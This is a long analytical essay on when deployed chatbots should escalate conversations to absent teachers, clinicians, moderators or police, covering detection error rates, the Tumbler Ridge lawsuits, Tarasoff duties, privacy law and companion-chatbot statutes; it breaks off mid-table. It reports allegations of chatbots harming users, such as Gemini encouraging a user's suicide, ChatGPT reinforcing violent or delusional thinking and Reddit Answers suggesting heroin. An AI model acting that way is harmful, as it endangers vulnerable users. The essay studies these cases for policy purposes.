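# When a deployed AI should hand a conversation to an absent teacher, clinician or moderator

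## The people involved, the possible actions and the two kinds of error

A handover happens when a conversational AI system, or the organisation running it, brings an outside person into a conversation. It may be a one-line notice to a teacher or a call that sends police to someone's home. Customer-service chatbots routinely make handovers, mostly to paid staff who are waiting for them. Handovers are harder when the person responsible for the user, such as a student's teacher, a patient's clinician or an online community's moderator, is not watching the conversation. Somebody then has to decide in advance which conversations should reach that person, how fast, and whether the user has any say. Most such policies deal with danger: suicide, self-harm, abuse and threats against others.

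### Three settings and the people in them

Suppose a school district gives its students a tutoring AI that runs at any hour, while its counsellors work only on weekdays. At seven on a Friday evening, a student who has been asking about fractions tells the tutor that nobody would notice if she were gone.

A clinic offers its patients a support chatbot to use between therapy sessions. One patient, whose next appointment is nine days away, mentions that he has stopped taking his medication and has hardly slept since Sunday.

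An online gaming community has an assistant that answers members' questions, and a few volunteer moderators in different time zones. A member tells the assistant that he has found another member's address and describes what he plans to do there.

These cases are invented, but the first two have close real counterparts. In the education news site EdSurge, Daniel Mollenkamp described a school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, who got a "severe" alert on her phone about an eighth grader at around 7 p.m. The alert came from Alongside, a platform whose chatbot students use outside school hours. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother and also called the police. The clinic case resembles Sage, a chatbot from the company Jimini Health that supports patients between appointments (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Their clinicians have full access to every exchange but may not be reading at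 the time.

The student, the patient and the gamer are users. The developer builds the AI model, and the operator (a school, clinic, platform or AI company) runs it for its users. The recipient is the absent teacher, clinician or moderator who would be told about the conversation or take it over. There may also be a reviewer, a trained person who reads a flagged conversation before anyone notifies the recipient.

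In practice, several organisations often share the operator's role. Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* is an interview with staff of MagicSchool, whose platform checks 8 to 10 million student messages a month. Anthropic develops the model that checks the messages, MagicSchool runs the platform, and each school district decides what follows an alert. The alert goes to the teacher. A policy that assigns a duty to "the operator" of such a system has to specify which organisation that is.

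The recipient may have had no part in choosing the AI. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that Reddit Answers, the site's AI product, suggested heroin and kratom to users interested in pain management. The app also showed links to its AI answers on threads in a community for family doctors, and moderators had no way to opt out. A platform could likewise switch on alerts and leave unpaid moderators to handle them.

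### What the recipient's absence changes

A teacher in the room can see a student's face and walk over. When the teacher is away, the most obvious loss is time. If an alert goes out at seven on Friday evening and the counsellor next opens her email at eight on Monday morning, it waits 61 hours. GoGuardian, which sells monitoring software to schools, lets districts pause its alerts outside school hours and gathers after-hours alerts into one email each morning. MagicSchool's staff mention pausing student chat rooms after classes and say that some districts pay outside companies whose staff review flagged messages at night. Online communities may have nobody to cover these hours. According to *Meeting Patients Where They're At* (2025), Reddit's r/SuicideWatch had nearly half a million members and 10 moderators, and moderators on the site generally cannot respond in real time.

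Each side also lacks information that the other has. The patient's therapist may know that he ended up in hospital the last time he stopped sleeping, while the chatbot may have only the text in front of it. But the therapist has not seen the conversation, so her judgement depends on how much of it the alert includes. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains that all alerts to teachers about its tutoring AI have the same format, however serious the matter. A teacher therefore has to open the conversation to learn whether it contains a swear word or a plan to do harm. SchoolAI, another classroom product, soundly advises schools to treat an alert as a prompt to look closer and "not a verdict", which leaves the judgement to someone who is new to the conversation.

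The handoff also interrupts whatever she was doing. It interrupted the Florida counsellor's evening, and it may interrupt a volunteer moderator's schoolwork. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), a paper on teenage moderators, notes that Discord, Reddit, Twitch and Facebook let users as young as 13 moderate, and that much of volunteer moderators' work is welcoming members and keeping discussion going. That work does not prepare a 13-year-old to receive another child's suicide note. An operator should find out who the moderators are before naming them as recipients.

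Finally, the user may not have chosen the recipient and may not know who it is. Khan Academy's tutor alerts the parent if a parent provided the child's account, and a teacher if a school district did. In the second case, a parent with a linked account can still read the flagged passage in the chat history. Either arrangement is reasonable for most children, but if a child has just written about violence at home, the alert may go to the person she fears.

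Users do not necessarily object to a person reading their conversations. Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, worked with ten adults with depression and eight clinicians in Hong Kong on a chatbot for use alongside psychiatric care. The ten adults supported human oversight of their conversations, provided that the rules on data were open and sensitive details were protected. However, they were advisers to the project, and none was in acute danger at the time.

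### The range of actions

An AI or its operator could take at least six actions, though people often frame the choice as whether or not to hand over the conversation. The actions differ in how much control they leave the user.

| Action | What it would mean for the student | Who else learns of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing the user to help | The tutor gives her the number of a crisis line | Nobody, unless she calls |
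| Offering to connect her | The tutor offers to open a chat with the crisis line | The person she agrees to talk to |
| Notifying with consent | The tutor asks whether it may tell her counsellor, and she agrees | The counsellor, with her knowledge |
| Notifying without consent | The counsellor gets an alert whatever she says | The counsellor, perhaps without her knowledge |
| Live transfer | A person on duty takes over the chat | That person, at once |
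| Emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew go to her home | The responders, her family, possibly the neighbours |

The order is approximate because how intrusive an action is also depends on whether the user agrees to it. A live transfer that the user has asked for is less intrusive than a notice sent without her knowledge. Active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person in crisis, can also happen with that person's agreement.

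Pointing the user to help is the most common response, and the only one available to an AI with no recipient to call on. It is not strictly a handover, since nobody new enters the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) gives zero to a reply that only does the task, a higher score to sympathy, a higher one again to a gentle or hedged suggestion ("maybe see your GP"), and a still higher one to a firm instruction to seek help. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the user to act. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which studied people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, found that the AI did not always succeed in bringing them to the point of acting.

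The person who receives an alert takes on the burden and decides what happens next. The Florida alert went to one counsellor. She decided to call the mother and the police, and a different counsellor might have called only one of them. An alert policy therefore leads to later actions that the operator does not control, so the operator ought to ask recipients beforehand what they would do.

Actions can also be combined. When MagicSchool's system flags a message, the teacher gets an alert and a separate AI tool replies to the student, with resources where appropriate. An operator can also restrict the AI. Education Week (2026) reported that Alongside disables its chat for a student who sends more than 60 messages in under three hours. This may curb overuse, but it could also cut off a student in distress who is talking to no one else.

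The available actions depend on the setting. The gaming community has no counsellor and no home address for the man making threats, though it may be able to warn the member he has threatened. The clinic has the patient's address, his history and probably a relative's phone number, so its policy can be much more fine-grained.

Systems that ignore these gradations annoy the people who use them. When the Hong Kong prototype found a word such as "suicidal" or "death" in a message, it suspended its ordinary replies and showed a fixed screen of hotline numbers. Lo and colleagues report that testers found the switch abrupt, particularly when the trigger was an everyday Cantonese exclamation that contains the word for "die" and means roughly "oh no". The clinicians regarded a safeguard of this kind as non-negotiable, but objected that it worked as a "binary interrupt" where a therapist would shift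 gradually. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) has grades for proper escalation and no escalation, but also for a response that is too weak and for one that is more urgent or restrictive than the message warrants. A tutor that gives the student a phone number when she needs a person that night has made an error, even though it responded.

Some school products already sort flags by urgency. Playlab collects ordinary flags into a digest every 72 hours and sends self-harm flags immediately. MagicSchool tells administrators that its yellow flags are informational and do not need to go beyond the teacher.

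### False alarms, misses and the arithmetic of rare events

Each of these actions is a yes-or-no choice, and there are two ways to get it wrong. A warranted case is a conversation that a qualified person with the relevant facts would want handed over. A false alarm is a handover of a conversation that was not a warranted case, and a miss is a warranted case that nobody handed over. Whether a case is warranted depends on a person's judgement, and qualified people differ. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. They rated replies, not handovers, but there is little reason to expect much closer agreement on handovers, which are harder to judge.

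Both errors do harm. MagicSchool's staff say that a missed message keeps a teacher from stepping in, and that unnecessary flags reduce educators' trust until they stop treating alerts as meaningful, which is known as alert fatigue.

The expected number of each kind of error depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are warranted cases. Sensitivity is the share of warranted cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it does not flag. Suppose the district's students have 100,000 conversations with the tutor in a week, 100 of those conversations are warranted cases, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

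| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The share of flags that are warranted cases is the positive predictive value. Here it is 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

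A counsellor who opens these flags will read about 21 harmless conversations for each one that needs her. The detector catches nearly all the warranted cases, but ordinary conversations outnumber them by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of the ordinary ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI makes the same point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

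The base rate in the example has a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages showed explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are percentages of users and messages, while the example's rate is based on conversations. They also cover ChatGPT's users in general, so a district should measure its own rate.

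The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They then applied a hypothetical algorithm to different populations, assuming it was ten times as likely to flag someone who would go on to have the predicted outcome as someone who would not. For suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%, the positive predictive value was 0.1%. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, it was 17% for suicide (base rate 2%) and 66% for repeated self-harm (base rate 16%). They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening. That conclusion does not apply directly to the district's tutor, because predicting what a patient will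 do within a year is harder than recognising what a student has just written, but the base rate affects the tutor's detector in the same way. The same detector at the same setting could work tolerably in the clinic and send the school's counsellors more false alarms than they can handle.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 125 adults were given a chatbot for two weeks, with a detector tuned for high sensitivity. The detector flagged ten of them. Clinicians read every flagged transcript within two hours and found that none warranted a phone call. The researchers had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so there were hardly any real cases to find, and the result cannot show how many the detector would have caught. It does show that a reviewer can keep mistaken flags from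 leading to needless calls. In the school example, the 1,998 mistaken flags become false alarms only if they reach the recipient without review, though a hurried reviewer may also dismiss some of the 95 that matter.

Raising the specificity of the tutor's detector would improve its positive predictive value far more than raising its sensitivity. If the detector caught all 100 warranted cases at the same specificity, the value would rise only slightly, to 4.8%. If it kept its 95% sensitivity and raised its specificity to 99.8%, false flags would fall to about 200 and the value would rise to 32%.

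Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. If the tutor only adds a helpline number to its reply, 21 needless mentions for each useful one do little harm. The same ratio would be intolerable if each flag sent the police to a student's home. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the system takes that action.

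## What the law requires, permits and forbids

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy. People reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. A court in California is now considering whether the company had a legal duty to tell anyone.

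### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). On review, the company had decided that the user had broken its usage policy, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer her to law enforcement. The ban did not stop her using ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for a handover, because it ends one conversation and the operator may lose sight of the user.

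O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company no longer expects a user to specify the target, means and timing of an attack before it treats serious harm as imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She does not say whether OpenAI reviewed other accounts it had banned under the old criteria. An operator that lowers its referral threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

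OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers assess what the automated systems flag, and a smaller set of cases goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording has moved from planning, which a reviewer can look for in the text, to risk, which requires a judgement about the person who wrote it.

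That same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account (Michigan Public, 2026). In an apology of this kind, a company admits that the outcome was wrong, but not that it broke a legal duty.

The remaining claims are allegations. The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). If that is true, the company overruled its own reviewers, which is much worse than failing to spot a danger. The plaintiffs also accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In one complaint,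 they allege that the model itself is defective because its makers built it to reinforce violent thoughts.

Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty people who were present at the shooting sued in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own suit, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). By November there were 41 suits.

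In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they depend on local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. In November, OpenAI filed further motions to dismiss, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 reports no ruling on either set of motions.

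On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the release of the user's chat logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how much information the reviewers had in June 2025. OpenAI is separately contesting a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

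### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his argument on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about psychotherapists. Claims that someone who hears of a danger in confidence must act on it usually start from this case.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors concluded that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational, got him to promise to stay away from her, and let him go. He then killed her, and her parents sued because nobody had warned her or them.

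The California Supreme Court's reasoning, in its final decision of 1976, has four steps:

1. A person ordinarily has no duty to control what somebody else does, or to warn the people he may hurt.
2. There is an exception where the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. The court held that treating a patient creates one.
3. The duty arises once the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim.
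4. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect that victim. Depending on the circumstances this may mean warning her, calling the police or doing something else.

The duty to protect is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to shield someone from a danger posed by a person under one's care. A therapist must judge and act as a competent colleague would, but need not predict correctly. The family could still sue the university even though its clinicians had already alerted the police, who did little. An operator that alerts one recipient and hears nothing back should not assume it has done enough.

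California put the duty to warn or protect into statute in 1985. A therapist there now satisfies it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. Lior counts 29 states where the duty is mandatory and 17 where it is permissive, meaning that a therapist may disclose a threat but need not. The other four recognise no such duty. A clinic with patients in several states may therefore have to disclose a threat in one state but have a choice in another.

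In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what a defendant had told him, despite legal privilege, because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. The decision permits such disclosure but does not establish a general duty to disclose.

### Whether the duty extends to AI companies

Lior argues that courts should recognise a duty of this kind for AI companies because, like therapists, these companies have special knowledge about dangerous users, and they already monitor for danger. She argues that disclosure would conflict less with confidentiality for software companies than for therapists, who breach a professional duty when they warn somebody. Courts could also ask whether a company acted reasonably once it knew of the danger, an ordinary negligence question, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective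 product. She would limit the duty to interactions that automated systems have flagged as potentially dangerous.

According to McIntyre, OpenAI argues that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That takes OpenAI outside the statute, but perhaps not outside the older principle behind it, since California courts have found special relationships well outside therapy. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a state appeal court held that a sports body had such a relationship with a coach who abused young athletes, because it could control his conduct. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2021 without deciding that point, but it set out a two-step test. The plaintiff must first show either a special relationship or that the defendant itself made the danger worse. The court then considers whether policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants,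 weigh against a duty. OpenAI could suspend an account, but it had no control over the user's life outside ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' allegation that the chatbot encouraged her may matter more than the comparison with therapists, because it would remove the need to show a special relationship.

Lior concedes that predicting violence is very hard even for trained psychotherapists, and that a company's reviewers may have less expertise. This concern is justified if every machine flag triggers the duty. With hundreds of millions of users, the false-alarm problem of the school district's tutor would recur on a vast scale, and police officers would be reading the false alarms. The concern carries much less weight once a qualified reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the threat is credible. The court then needs to ask only whether the company acted reasonably on its own staff's judgement,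 not whether it could have predicted the attack, which is why the allegation about the two employees is so important.

Many violent conversations name no victim, and California's courts have treated this as decisive. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. He killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because nobody could have known which child he would kill. Washington's Supreme Court instead extended a psychiatrist's duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never threatened by name, in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). The outcome of a case like Tumbler Ridge could therefore depend on which approach a court adopts, and on whether "the people at my school" count as identifiable victims. It is still possible to warn the police when no particular person can be warned.

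Sometimes there is a known victim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a complaint by a woman, suing as Doe, who says she reported a user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow it up. If she can prove that, OpenAI would have little defence in arguing that the harm was hard to predict or that no victim was named.

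The privacy objection is harder to answer. An AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist does. Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies to watch their users more closely and hand governments sensitive information, and that this might in some circumstances breach the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. Companies are already under attack for their monitoring, and two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over human review of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Lior's point that confidentiality norms are weak online is also less reassuring than she suggests, since users may confide in a chatbot precisely because they think nobody is reading. But a duty limited to conversations that a reviewer has already read would govern what the company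 does next without requiring it to read more.

If only knowledge brings liability, a company can avoid liability by not looking. Lior expects courts to reject this wilful blindness. They may, and the words "should determine" in *Tarasoff* give them a way to do it, but there is no settled professional standard for what a chatbot company should notice. A legislature can address the incentive more directly by requiring detection whether or not the company would be liable for what it finds.

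The narrow version of the duty best withstands these objections. It would require the company to take reasonable steps to protect the people at risk when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is serious and credible. Most flags would be left to the company's discretion. No court has yet adopted this version for an AI company.

OpenAI's free-speech argument is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech at an early stage of a case against the companion service Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*). Her ruling does not bind the California court. In any case, the argument fits claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claim that OpenAI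 should have called the police.

### When the danger is to the user

*Tarasoff* concerned a danger to someone other than the patient. Most conversations that worry a school or clinic involve a danger to the user, and different law applies to those cases.

*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, is the clearest example. A father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son Jonathan into what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship and encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could be together. Lior writes that, according to the complaint, Jonathan's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it. Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. It also says Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred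 Jonathan to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. As of April 2026, Google had not filed a formal answer in court.

The 38 flags are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Fortune (2026) quotes the family's lawyer as saying it is unclear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming conversations. If none did, Google had only a classifier's outputs, while OpenAI had its staff's judgment. A fantasy about death might also set off the same detector repeatedly, so the flags cannot be counted as 38 independent pieces of evidence. They are still a good reason for a person to review the conversations. An operator that counts flags by account can automatically send the third or fourth to a reviewer, and it will have trouble explaining to a court why it did not.

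Lior sees reasons to extend the duty to self-harm, perhaps by requiring a warning to the authorities or a designated family member. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), however, a California appeal court refused to require even a psychiatrist to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, reasoning that *Tarasoff* was about protecting others from violence. It accepted that he could still be liable to his patient for poor care. For chatbots, this suggests that a claim for careless treatment of the user is more likely to succeed than one for failing to call her family.

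Plaintiffs have largely relied on product-liability claims. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user named Shamblin, which alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it lacked "robust crisis escalation" and failed to end conversations about self-harm. National Law Review reports a growing number of such suits against AI companies. If one succeeds, a company could owe damages for failing to hand over a conversation, even though no statute requires it to do so. But a claim that succeeds for one danger may not succeed for another. Daily Journal reported that Judge Seeborg, in a federal case against OpenAI over a murder and suicide, noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew of, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

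### What teachers, clinicians and moderators already owe

The recipients have duties of their own, mostly much older than chatbots, and an alert can bring those duties into play.

Every US state requires certain professionals to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and teachers and clinicians are almost always among them. In California, a mandated reporter who reasonably suspects abuse must call the police or a child-protection agency immediately, or as soon as practicable, and send a written report within 36 hours. The duty is personal, so telling the head teacher or a parent does not discharge it. An AI tutor is not a mandated reporter, but a teacher who reads its alert that a child has described being beaten at home probably is. In some states, such as Texas, the duty falls on anyone with reasonable cause to believe that abuse has happened, which could include a vendor's reviewer.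 A policy should therefore name the agency to call, say who calls it, and keep such cases out of any channel that automatically alerts the parents.

Suicide risk alone does not fall under these reporting laws, but negligence law may impose a duty to act. In *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County* (1991), friends of a 13-year-old girl told school counsellors that she was talking of killing herself. The counsellors questioned her, she denied it, and they did not tell her parents. She died soon afterwards. Maryland's highest court held that counsellors who have notice of a student's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. Other states are less demanding, and many give public schools some immunity. In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the top court in Massachusetts limited a university's duty largely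 to cases where it actually knows of a recent attempt or a stated plan.

The key issue in *Eisel* is notice. Suppose the tutor's alert about the student who says nobody would notice if she were gone reaches the counsellor's inbox on Friday evening, but nobody reads it until Monday. The family's lawyer will say the school had notice on Friday, and the school will say it had notice on Monday. Courts have not yet settled this question for AI alerts. A school that advertises round-the-clock monitoring but has nobody on duty is in a weaker position than one that tells students and parents when staff read alerts.

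Clinicians owe their patients competent care, which for a suicidal patient includes assessing and responding to the risk. If a clinic gives patients a chatbot and tells them clinicians can see the conversations, a patient may reasonably expect someone to read them. The man who has stopped his medication and hardly slept since Sunday has not threatened anyone, so *Tarasoff* is irrelevant to him. The question for the clinic is whether a competent service would have left his messages unread for nine days.

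A volunteer moderator in the United States has no general duty to rescue a stranger, and *Tarasoff* did not involve anyone in a position like that of a moderator with no authority over members' lives. The platform may have duties that its volunteers do not. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to a national clearing house. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Messages from the member who has found another member's address and describes what he will do there would very likely raise that suspicion. Messages on the community's own pages count as hosted content, but it is less clear whether a private conversation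 with an AI assistant does.

### When an operator may disclose

An operator that wants to make a handover but isn't obliged to needs to be sure that privacy law allows it. The main US, Canadian and European statutes all contain an emergency exception, but they differ in how serious the emergency must be and who may be told.

The US Stored Communications Act bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. Its emergency exception lets a provider give relevant contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers disclosure to the police but not to a friend, a sister or a private therapist, which would require the user's consent or another exception. A company can get that consent beforehand,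 as OpenAI proposed in April 2026 with a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

It is doubtful whether the Act applies to chatbots. OpenAI relied on it to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company had failed to show that it covers ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned sealing and rested on the arguments before her, so another court could conclude otherwise. A cautious operator can design its policy to comply with the Act anyway. Even if the Act applies, it would not have stopped OpenAI from calling the police if the company believed there was an emergency.

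HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health providers and their contractors. A clinic's chatbot vendor may pass a conversation to the patient's own clinician as part of treatment, even when there is no emergency. The clinic may also tell someone else without the patient's agreement if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public, and if the recipient is reasonably able to prevent or lessen that threat. The recipient may be a relative, the police or the intended victim. HIPAA does not apply to a consumer chatbot merely because people discuss their health with it.

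In US schools, FERPA protects education records, which usually include a school's logs of its students' conversations with an AI tutor. Staff with a legitimate educational interest may see these logs at any time, so the tutor can alert a student's counsellor even when there is no emergency. The school may share them outside its staff when it identifies an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety and the recipient needs the information to protect that person. It must record the threat and whom it told. The US Department of Education will not second-guess the school's decision if it had a rational basis at the time.

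Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. An operator subject to PIPEDA should draft that notice before its first emergency.

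The European Union's GDPR permits processing personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means their life. For sensitive data, including health data, this exception applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult who types a clear refusal to involve her sister may well be capable of consenting, so the operator would need another legal basis, often one in national law. Britain's data law has the same structure and includes a specific condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk. If there is time, asking for consent is therefore often the legally safest and least intrusive option.

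These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, although an operator that stays silent may be negligent. They cover only what the emergency calls for. Sending a parent one flagged passage is much easier to defend than sending a year of conversations.

### What companion-chatbot laws demand

Legislatures have begun to regulate chatbots directly. So far, the two best-known US statutes require operators to point users to help, but neither requires them to tell anyone else.

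California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, broadly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. It must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report yearly to the state on its referrals, without users' personal details. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

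New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must then refer the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The detection requirement partly addresses the worry that companies prefer not to look for signs of danger, but it covers only self-harm and would not have applied to a user planning to attack a school.

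Whether these acts apply to a product depends on what it can do. The clinic's chatbot, which supports a patient between appointments and remembers him, probably falls under SB 243. A tutor that only explains fractions probably does not, but one that chats with lonely students at night might. SB 243 exempts a video-game bot only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or other matters unrelated to the game, so the gaming community's assistant could lose the exemption if it can talk about such subjects. An operator who is unsure whether the acts apply can show the helpline anyway, with little downside.

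Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025. Its statute forbids licensed professionals to let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states, though they may use AI for administrative support. A clinic there that offered clients a chatbot between sessions might therefore break the law even if the chatbot alerted a clinician when a client needed one.

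Canada has so far obtained promises from OpenAI. In the February letter, O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, keep strengthening the referral criteria with the government, direct distressed users to local helplines and improve the detection of banned users who return. Only the first two concern telling a third party. The promises come from one company, which can revise them as it has already revised its criteria.

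The table brings the duties, permissions and limits together. Where an entry depends on one state's or country's law, it names the place.

| Situation | Duty | Permission | Prohibition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's reviewers judge that a user may attack others | Unsettled in the US; the Tumbler Ridge suits ask a court to recognise one | US: tell the police in an emergency | If the Stored Communications Act applies, no contents to private persons without consent or another exception |
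| An adult tells a companion chatbot that she is suicidal | California and New York: refer her to crisis services | Tell a contact she has agreed to; US: tell the police if her life is in danger | EU: without consent, sharing health data needs a specific legal basis |
| A student tells a school's tutor that she is suicidal | Maryland: counsellors with notice must take reasonable steps; other states vary | FERPA: tell school staff who need to know; tell others in an emergency | No wider disclosure than the emergency calls for |
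| A student describes abuse at home | US: teachers and other mandated reporters must report it to the authorities | The mandatory report needs no consent from the parents | California: telling a supervisor does not replace the report |
| A patient threatens an identifiable person | Mandatory for therapists in 29 states | HIPAA: tell the police, the target or others able to lessen a serious and imminent threat | No disclosure under that rule to people who cannot help |
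| A patient is a danger to himself | Competent care; in California, no *Tarasoff* duty to warn the family | HIPAA: tell his own clinician at any time; tell others if the threat is serious and imminent | Illinois: professionals may not let an AI conduct therapeutic conversations |
| A community member threatens another | EU: a hosting service must inform the authorities; US: no general duty on a volunteer moderator | US: the platform may tell the police in an emergency | The limits on disclosing private messages still apply |

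## Choosing the recipient and making the handover

Within these legal limits, an operator can often choose among several recipients. The school district could send the tutor's alert to the student's teacher, her counsellor, her mother or the police, and each would respond differently.

### What each recipient can do

Individuals vary a good deal, so the table describes only what is typical.

| Recipient | Authority to act | Training | Hours | Knowledge of the user | Capacity to do harm |
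|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Can act within the school; must report suspected abuse | Little on suicide risk | School hours | Sees the student most days | Discipline, embarrassment |
| School counsellor | Same as a teacher; can also assess the student | Moderate to good | School hours | Good if they have met | An unwanted call home |
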